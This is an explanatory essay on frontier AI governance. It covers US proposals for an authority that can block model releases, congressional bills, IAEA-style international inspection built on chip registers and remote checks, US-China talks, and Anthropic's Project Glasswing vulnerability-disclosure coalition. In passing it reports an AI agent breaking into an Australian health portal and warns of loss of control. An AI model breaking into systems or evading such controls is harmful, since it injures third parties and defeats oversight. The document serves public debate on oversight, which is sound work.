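Only Anthropic's plan therefore makes the strongest form of the case for a public authority that can block a release, and even that plan hedges the power to block. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would test a model, but the developer would decide whether to release it. This would still improve on the present arrangement, because a developer that ignored a government warning would have to do so openly, and a court could later ask why.

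### Who has the last word

Anthropic proposes a public authority that can use private evaluators, while Hassabis proposes an industry body that works under a public agency. In practice, an agency that oversees an industry-funded body usually reviews decisions the body has already made, whereas under a public authority, officials or judges make the decision themselves and can reject the evaluator's advice. Leaving the decision to them also avoids much of the constitutional trouble over private organisations that regulate their competitors.

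The other difference is timing. Hassabis would begin with voluntary review, whereas a statute can bind every covered developer from the day it takes effect. Yet these plans would also phase in the hardest duties, because developers cannot pass tests that do not exist yet. A sensible law could delay those duties and start others at once, since a company does not need a new testing method to report stolen weights, protect whistleblowers or refrain from lying about its safety work.

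### Delay and the shortage of staff

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on things "that do not yet exist". There are no agreed methods for evaluating severe risks, no measures of loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no certified assessors. Putting these in place would take years, and the blueprint covers them in single sentences.

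OpenAI would add the center's duties gradually, as the center gets the money and people for them. It would let the center hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, as the government did for its semiconductor programme, and would bring in researchers temporarily. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature set of independent evaluators, but would start with the existing ones and license them later. That is faster, though the first reviews would come from a few small organisations that already depend on the developers for access.

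OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines makes the staffing problem more serious. Suppose the law allowed 30 days for each evaluation and the center had only enough staff to test one model at a time. If two companies submitted models in the same week, one model could launch untested. The rule protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it would also let Congress weaken the scheme just by cutting the center's already small budget.

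The congressional paper draws on agencies that already employ weapons scientists and disease experts, which should help. Its response to people who doubt that the government can do the job is that they have "lost faith that we can do hard things". It does not estimate how many examiners the companies would need or specify who would train them.

Delay is also dangerous because AI will keep advancing in the meantime. Amodei thinks that even the measures governments were starting to take in June were at least a year behind AI's progress. If he is right, that is a reason to prefer a rough law soon to a careful one in three years, provided that an agency can revise it.

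### Political misuse

A practical worry is that an authority that can block a dangerous model can also block a model because its maker has annoyed the president. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

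Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four listed dangers and add protection against favouritism. Anthropic's framework suggests several ways to do this. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself, and it might have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A developer could get a quick hearing before a judge. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The congressional paper would confine its examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions.

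Anthropic suggests that the agency might be forbidden to act on its own assessment of risk, so that officials could not invent a danger to punish a company. This is the strongest of these protections, but it would also stop honest officials from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed, including one they knew about only from classified intelligence. That would give up one of the main advantages of using a government. A better compromise might be to let the agency act on its own evidence but require it to persuade a judge within days, in a closed hearing if necessary.

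Even without a new blocking power, officials could misuse the powers they already have, which they used to restrict Anthropic's models. A narrow statute would give companies a set procedure and a way to challenge decisions in court. It would help less if officials could still bypass that procedure by using export controls.

Critics also suspect the motives behind the proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would be accused of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the testing. The revenue and spending thresholds address part of this complaint, because most small developers would be exempt.

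### Models that never reach the public

A power to block only public releases would miss some of the worst cases. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. Anthropic's risk reports would describe the riskier internal models, but its framework does not clearly let the agency halt a training run. Resident examiners would be much better placed to see a training run going wrong, but the congressional paper does not give them the power to stop it.

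### The bills in Congress

When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios judged that its ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Those ideas had one forerunner, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have required developers to give the Energy Department information on advanced models before deploying them, and fined those who refused at least $1 million a day, according to MeriTalk. Refusing for a month would have cost at least $30 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

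The Hugging Face attack quickly changed the debate. In July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally proposed independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to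 regulate frontier AI*).

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

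The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes further than any of the three plans above. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties, so OpenAI would have been liable for the damage to Hugging Face. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

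Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a law that lets a public authority block a release will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

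## The case for an international institution

Even if Congress gave an American agency the power to block releases, a developer could still launch its model abroad, and a hacker could use it against American hospitals. Thieves could copy weights from a data centre in one country and run them in another to attack a third. American systems can also cause harm abroad. Australia had no say in how OpenAI controlled the agent that broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026.

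Governments can also undercut each other's rules. Data centres bring investment, so a country might keep its rules lax to attract developers, and its neighbours might then relax theirs. David Sacks opposed having Washington review models partly because he feared China would take the lead. A rule that bound both the United States and China would address much of that concern, so even people who mainly want a domestic law have a reason to want an international one.

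American allies have another reason to want an international institution. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which showed other governments how much their access to the best AI depended on Washington.

### Altman's forum

Days after that order, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set out the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing that government representatives and independent experts agree on standards and assess what models can do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman wrote that the forum could also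 "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". One of his examples was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. For example, a country with no frontier developer might want the best models to defend its banks. To get them, it might have to protect any weights stored in its data centres and report incidents promptly. If it stopped, its banks would lose the models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters after the lunch that standards could be a path to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". OpenAI would lose little by offering this access, because every country that joined would be a potential customer.

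Access would be a weak inducement for China, which has capable models of its own, or for a country content with open-weight models that anyone can download. Access would also depend on the American government, and countries would want assurance that Washington could not cut them off while they followed the rules. To provide it, the United States would have to give up some control. Sharing a dual-use technology also has risks. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

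The forum's power over the developers is less clear. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that financial standards worked because breaking them had consequences. Countries that ignored the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, risked being blacklisted, and national regulators made banks obey the Basel rules on capital. An AI forum would need a similar penalty and a way to detect violations.

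### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) tries to solve both problems by controlling chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. By 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

Belfield's first institution is national regulation. A company would have to notify its government before a frontier training run and show that its security was good enough. Later it might need permission both to start the run and to release the model. A company that refused could not accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model.

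The second is an International AI Agency, which would set common standards, check compliance and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Its checks would become more intrusive over time:

- At first, staff would compare companies' documents with their promises. If a company had promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model, for example, the agency would check whether independent auditors had found it.
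- Next, auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn that it was busy without seeing the computation.
- Eventually, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They might also test whether the site's procedures met the standards.

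Inspectors can detect tampering by checking a small random sample of chips. If someone had tampered with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. They could leave most of the building alone, which matters to companies worried about trade secrets.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to admit the inspectors. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield wants the agreement to prevent "compute havens", countries whose weak rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. Stockpiling chips would not help a haven for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

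Each chip would have an identity number in a register, and the last recorded owner would be responsible if the chip went missing. Auditors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Some chips might also need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working, so their supplier could disable them remotely.

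A few countries could start this scheme, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, and the main ones are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By contrast, each item of nuclear equipment that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the register.

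Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training at a few heavily protected sites. Fewer sites would be easier to guard, and he considers a joint project more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. But a rival government might find it hard to distinguish the project from a weapons programme.

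Belfield expects establishing these institutions to take years or decades. He acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check all their nuclear material.

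Much of this work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the material that enters and leaves, then measures the stock, usually once a year. Inspectors examine the records, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

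If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and ends with 187 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. That could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out. This makes large plants difficult to check, because a 1% measurement error at one that handles 8 tonnes a year is 80 kg.

### Iraq and North Korea

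Iraq joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked Iraq's accounts of its nuclear material and found no sign that any was missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had left a secret programme out of those accounts and had been working on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at undeclared sites and some at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

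In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors find hidden nuclear programmes. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of enriched uranium. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but a country that wants to hide something can decline it.

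In North Korea, the inspectors did find evidence of cheating. Samples they took in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, and other governments could not agree on a penalty severe enough to stop North Korea.

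An AI agency would therefore have to check declared data centres and look for undeclared ones. It would also need a way to punish a country that left. Belfield's scheme has an advantage because such a country would lose its supply of new chips. But the country would keep the models it had already trained, and it would keep the chips it had already bought unless suppliers could disable them.

Speed is another problem, since AI companies release new models every few months. The IAEA had existed for well over a decade before it had a standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material, and for 40 years before it had the Additional Protocol.

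### The inspection that nobody requests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a major advantage over the IAEA because the chemical weapons treaty, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to all its members. The NPT, by contrast, does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. Russia and the United States destroyed their declared stocks under OPCW verification, and the United States finished in 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, so businesses with trade secrets can tolerate international inspection.

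The treaty also has a remedy for the problem the IAEA faced in Iraq. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, even if that country never declared the site. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected country can cover equipment or log off computers to protect unrelated secrets.

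No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. Members did not request one even against Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

The power may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. For AI, it would be safer to let the agency choose sites itself or at random, so that inspections would not depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

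### What could an AI inspector count?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Many of them identify chips as AI's closest counterpart to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The comparison is much weaker for other things a developer needs to protect.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Would a theft leave a gap in the stock? | Could the owner get it back? |
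|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes | Sometimes |
| Advanced chips | Yes, with a register and physical checks | Yes | Sometimes; suppliers might also disable the chips |
| Model weights | No, because copies are identical and easy to hide | No | No, because other copies may exist |
| Algorithms | No, because people can remember them or rediscover them | No | No |

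If someone copied a model's weights, an inspector who used the nuclear formula would find nothing missing. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

Better algorithms weaken chip controls more gradually. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today and researchers halve that number every year. After three years, the same run would need only 12,500, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

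Hatz reports other common objections to an "IAEA for AI", including the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies and disagreement about the risks. Baker, another author in the review, is more hopeful. He argues that governments might make AI no harder to verify than nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and developed the necessary methods early. That seems plausible for very large training runs, but this approach would not help an agency find stolen weights or stop hackers from misusing a model.

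Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy is useful partly because the differences show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. For example, Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime American bomb project despite its extreme security. An international body should therefore try to contain dangerous models and also help countries prepare in case they leak.

### Why Washington and Beijing resist inspection

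Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States has most of the leading companies and could regulate them itself, so it sees little reason to accept foreign constraints. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Each government also fears that the other might reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage.

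Existing institutions are poorly placed to change the minds of governments and companies. The UN can rarely overrule powerful members, and its search for consensus tends to produce weak agreements. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. Governments and companies also disagree about what counts as good evidence of danger, so an inspector's report might lead to a new dispute. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

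China's objection applies mainly to inspectors who want to test models. Belfield's remote checks would not reveal weights, but they would show outsiders where China's chips are and how heavily it uses them. American companies and officials would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors. Belfield therefore expects an agency made up of American allies, without China.

China might also see the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. Soviet leaders thought it would cement American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses. The NPT became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that China already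 faces controls on advanced chips and that his proposed agreement would at least give it a way to get them loosened.

The NPT also left the strongest powers free to keep their weapons. An AI agency that inspected everyone except the United States and China would miss most frontier development, so it would have to ask more of those two countries than the IAEA asked of the nuclear powers. Resistance to inspection can weaken, however. Soviet governments refused on-site arms inspections for decades, and early agreements relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, but in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under a treaty with the United States on medium-range missiles. Satellites could help locate large AI data centres today, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

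### The talks of 2026

The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, which included commitments on protecting children from harmful AI. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the leaders did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers. The forum Altman proposed had not been created.

In July all 193 UN members took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. In written submissions beforehand, governments prioritised help with building AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups prioritised safety. A UN scientific panel presented evidence on AI's risks, but its leaders declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise its work. The dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

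Meanwhile, the two powers were building separate groups. At a conference in Shanghai that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country joined, and experts at a Brookings discussion saw few clear commitments in it. The United States had already expanded Pax Silica, its coalition on chip and mineral supply chains, to 24 signatories. The coalition's declaration is not binding, but one of its projects is a platform for tracking the origin of chips and other goods, starting with ports in Panama. A register like Belfield's could grow out of a similar platform.

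Direct talks between the United States and China made more progress than Chatham House had expected. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May to start official discussions on AI. At the UN on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation and warned that people could lose control of AI systems (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Later that week Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

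Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. But analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Xi called for cooperation on safety, but Trump rejected global regulation and warned that rules could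 hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Three days before the summit, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said China had placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. But if China catches up, Belfield's allies will lose their main way to persuade it to join. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

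### Starting without China

Belfield's plan could start without China. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. An agreement among the United States and its allies could therefore cover most of the largest training sites.

In the earlier example, five companies each had a 0.95 chance of avoiding a serious breach. If four of them formed such a coalition and raised their chances to 0.99, the chance that all five avoid a breach would rise from 0.77 to 0.91. If the fifth company were much more careless, at 0.70, the same improvement would raise the overall chance only from 0.57 to 0.67. A partial coalition is therefore worth having, but it cannot fully offset the risk from a reckless outsider. Its members could prepare their defences together, but they could not stop an attacker from using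 the outsider's model.

Members might also hesitate to slow down while China continued. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests the Trump administration would reject a limit on speed that did not bind China. Common security standards are easier to accept because protecting weights from thieves also helps the companies that own them.

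A duty to warn other countries would be easier still, since it needs no inspectors. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border. According to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI has proposed shared ways to classify and report AI incidents, both in tests and in the real world. The company wants national AI safety institutes to help set the standards. If a system like this had a binding deadline, Australia could have learned about the breach of its health portal within days instead of three months.

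## What Project Glasswing achieved as a coalition led by one company

A company can organise a shared defence without a law or a treaty. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer the public. The project is the best test yet of how far one company can protect people who are not its customers.

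### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic had built the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for general use, but discovered that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to the machine.

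On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Both groups could use it to search their own systems and open-source code. Anyone may use and modify open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

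Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners that used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The credits covered only use of the model, but the volunteers who had to read the reports and repair the code also needed time and money.

The launch announcement said that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone". It suggested that "an independent, third-party body" with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be the best place for the work.

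### How a report reaches someone who can fix the flaw

Glasswing depends on a much older shared system. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between machines and disabled thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Some administrators quickly worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling the others, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had funded a permanent contact point, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

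Most people who look for flaws now practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the developer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing the details. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the usual limit as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Secrecy protects users while the developer works on the repair, and the deadline discourages the developer from ignoring the report. When several companies' products share a flaw, the CERT center can help them release their patches together.

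All these people also need a common name for each flaw. Since 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue with US government money. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's developers have fixed it, and a hospital can use the CVE number to ask suppliers whether their equipment has the repaired version.

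This system nearly lost its catalogue in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Several CVE board members then announced a foundation to make the catalogue less dependent on one government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database. CVE survived, and the security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries for 2026 by early November. But the episode showed that even a coalition like Glasswing, with $100 million to spend on finding flaws, can still depend on a contract that one government office fails to renew.

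### What the coalition found and fixed

In Project Glasswing's first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The partners reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed.

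The record for open-source software is much more detailed. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and estimated that they contained 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious. If the unchecked flaws were confirmed at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious.

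Anthropic (2026) updated its public count on 2 November. The newer figures include less serious flaws and the work of other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws only | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | No total for all flaws |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
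| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Nobody had checked some of the reported flaws, because certain maintainers asked to see everything immediately. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws across all severities in May, of which 97 had been patched. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

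VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, taken from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The ledger includes details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain why its count is lower than the total of 629. On either count, maintainers have fixed fewer than 2% of the possible flaws that Claude models have found.

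Maintainers have released 629 patches, but a hospital or power company is still exposed until it installs them, so even that number overstates how much safer users are. Anthropic acknowledges this but does not publish data on how widely the patches have been installed.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

A model can search thousands of files at once, but a person has to deal with each result. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it, then writes a report. The maintainer then has to design a fix and make sure it does not break anything else. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

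Between late May and early November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The real backlog is probably a little smaller, since some reports are mistaken and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

Businesses fix their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own software, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They did so with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. These businesses had paid staff and could change the code without persuading an overworked volunteer to do it.

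Anthropic ran short of reviewers too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. The November update lowers that count to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reports duplicated the company's other findings and that it had withdrawn others.

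This saved Anthropic's reviewers time but took up the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the flaws its reviewers check are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer sees no need to fix. It is also weak evidence about reports that no reviewer has seen. Curl is an unusually hard case, because other people and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly.

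Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a programme that worked well would also produce a low number, because Anthropic told maintainers about the flaws first and kept the details from everyone else.

### How much of the gain came from the model?

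In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier called the belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true". He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Three days later, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Finding a flaw means spotting a mistake in the code, while exploiting it means working out exactly what to send the program so that the mistake lets an attacker in.

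Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

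The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the CVE catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview first scanned curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

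If that is right, much of what Glasswing found came from organising and paying for the search, which other companies could do with ordinary models. Withholding Mythos Preview mattered more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Attackers can often locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch, so a model that quickly writes working exploits leaves users less time to install the patch.

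Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint about secrecy. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the report's contents. When it later releases the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered the text. This stops Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but only the maintainer or another expert can judge whether a flaw was worth fixing.

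### One company at the door

According to Liverton Security, Stenberg objected early on that the first group of partners left out many projects the internet depends on. Maintainers outside the programme might still benefit, since Anthropic could scan their open-source code without admitting them, but they could not choose what the model examined or when the reports arrived.

Choosing the defenders also gave Anthropic commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how both companies had begun to decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security services, and a competitor without access could lose customers to them. Two other partners, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. They also run some of the world's most important software, and nothing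 suggests that Anthropic chose them because of their investments, but an outside body could have proved more easily that the investments didn't influence its choice.

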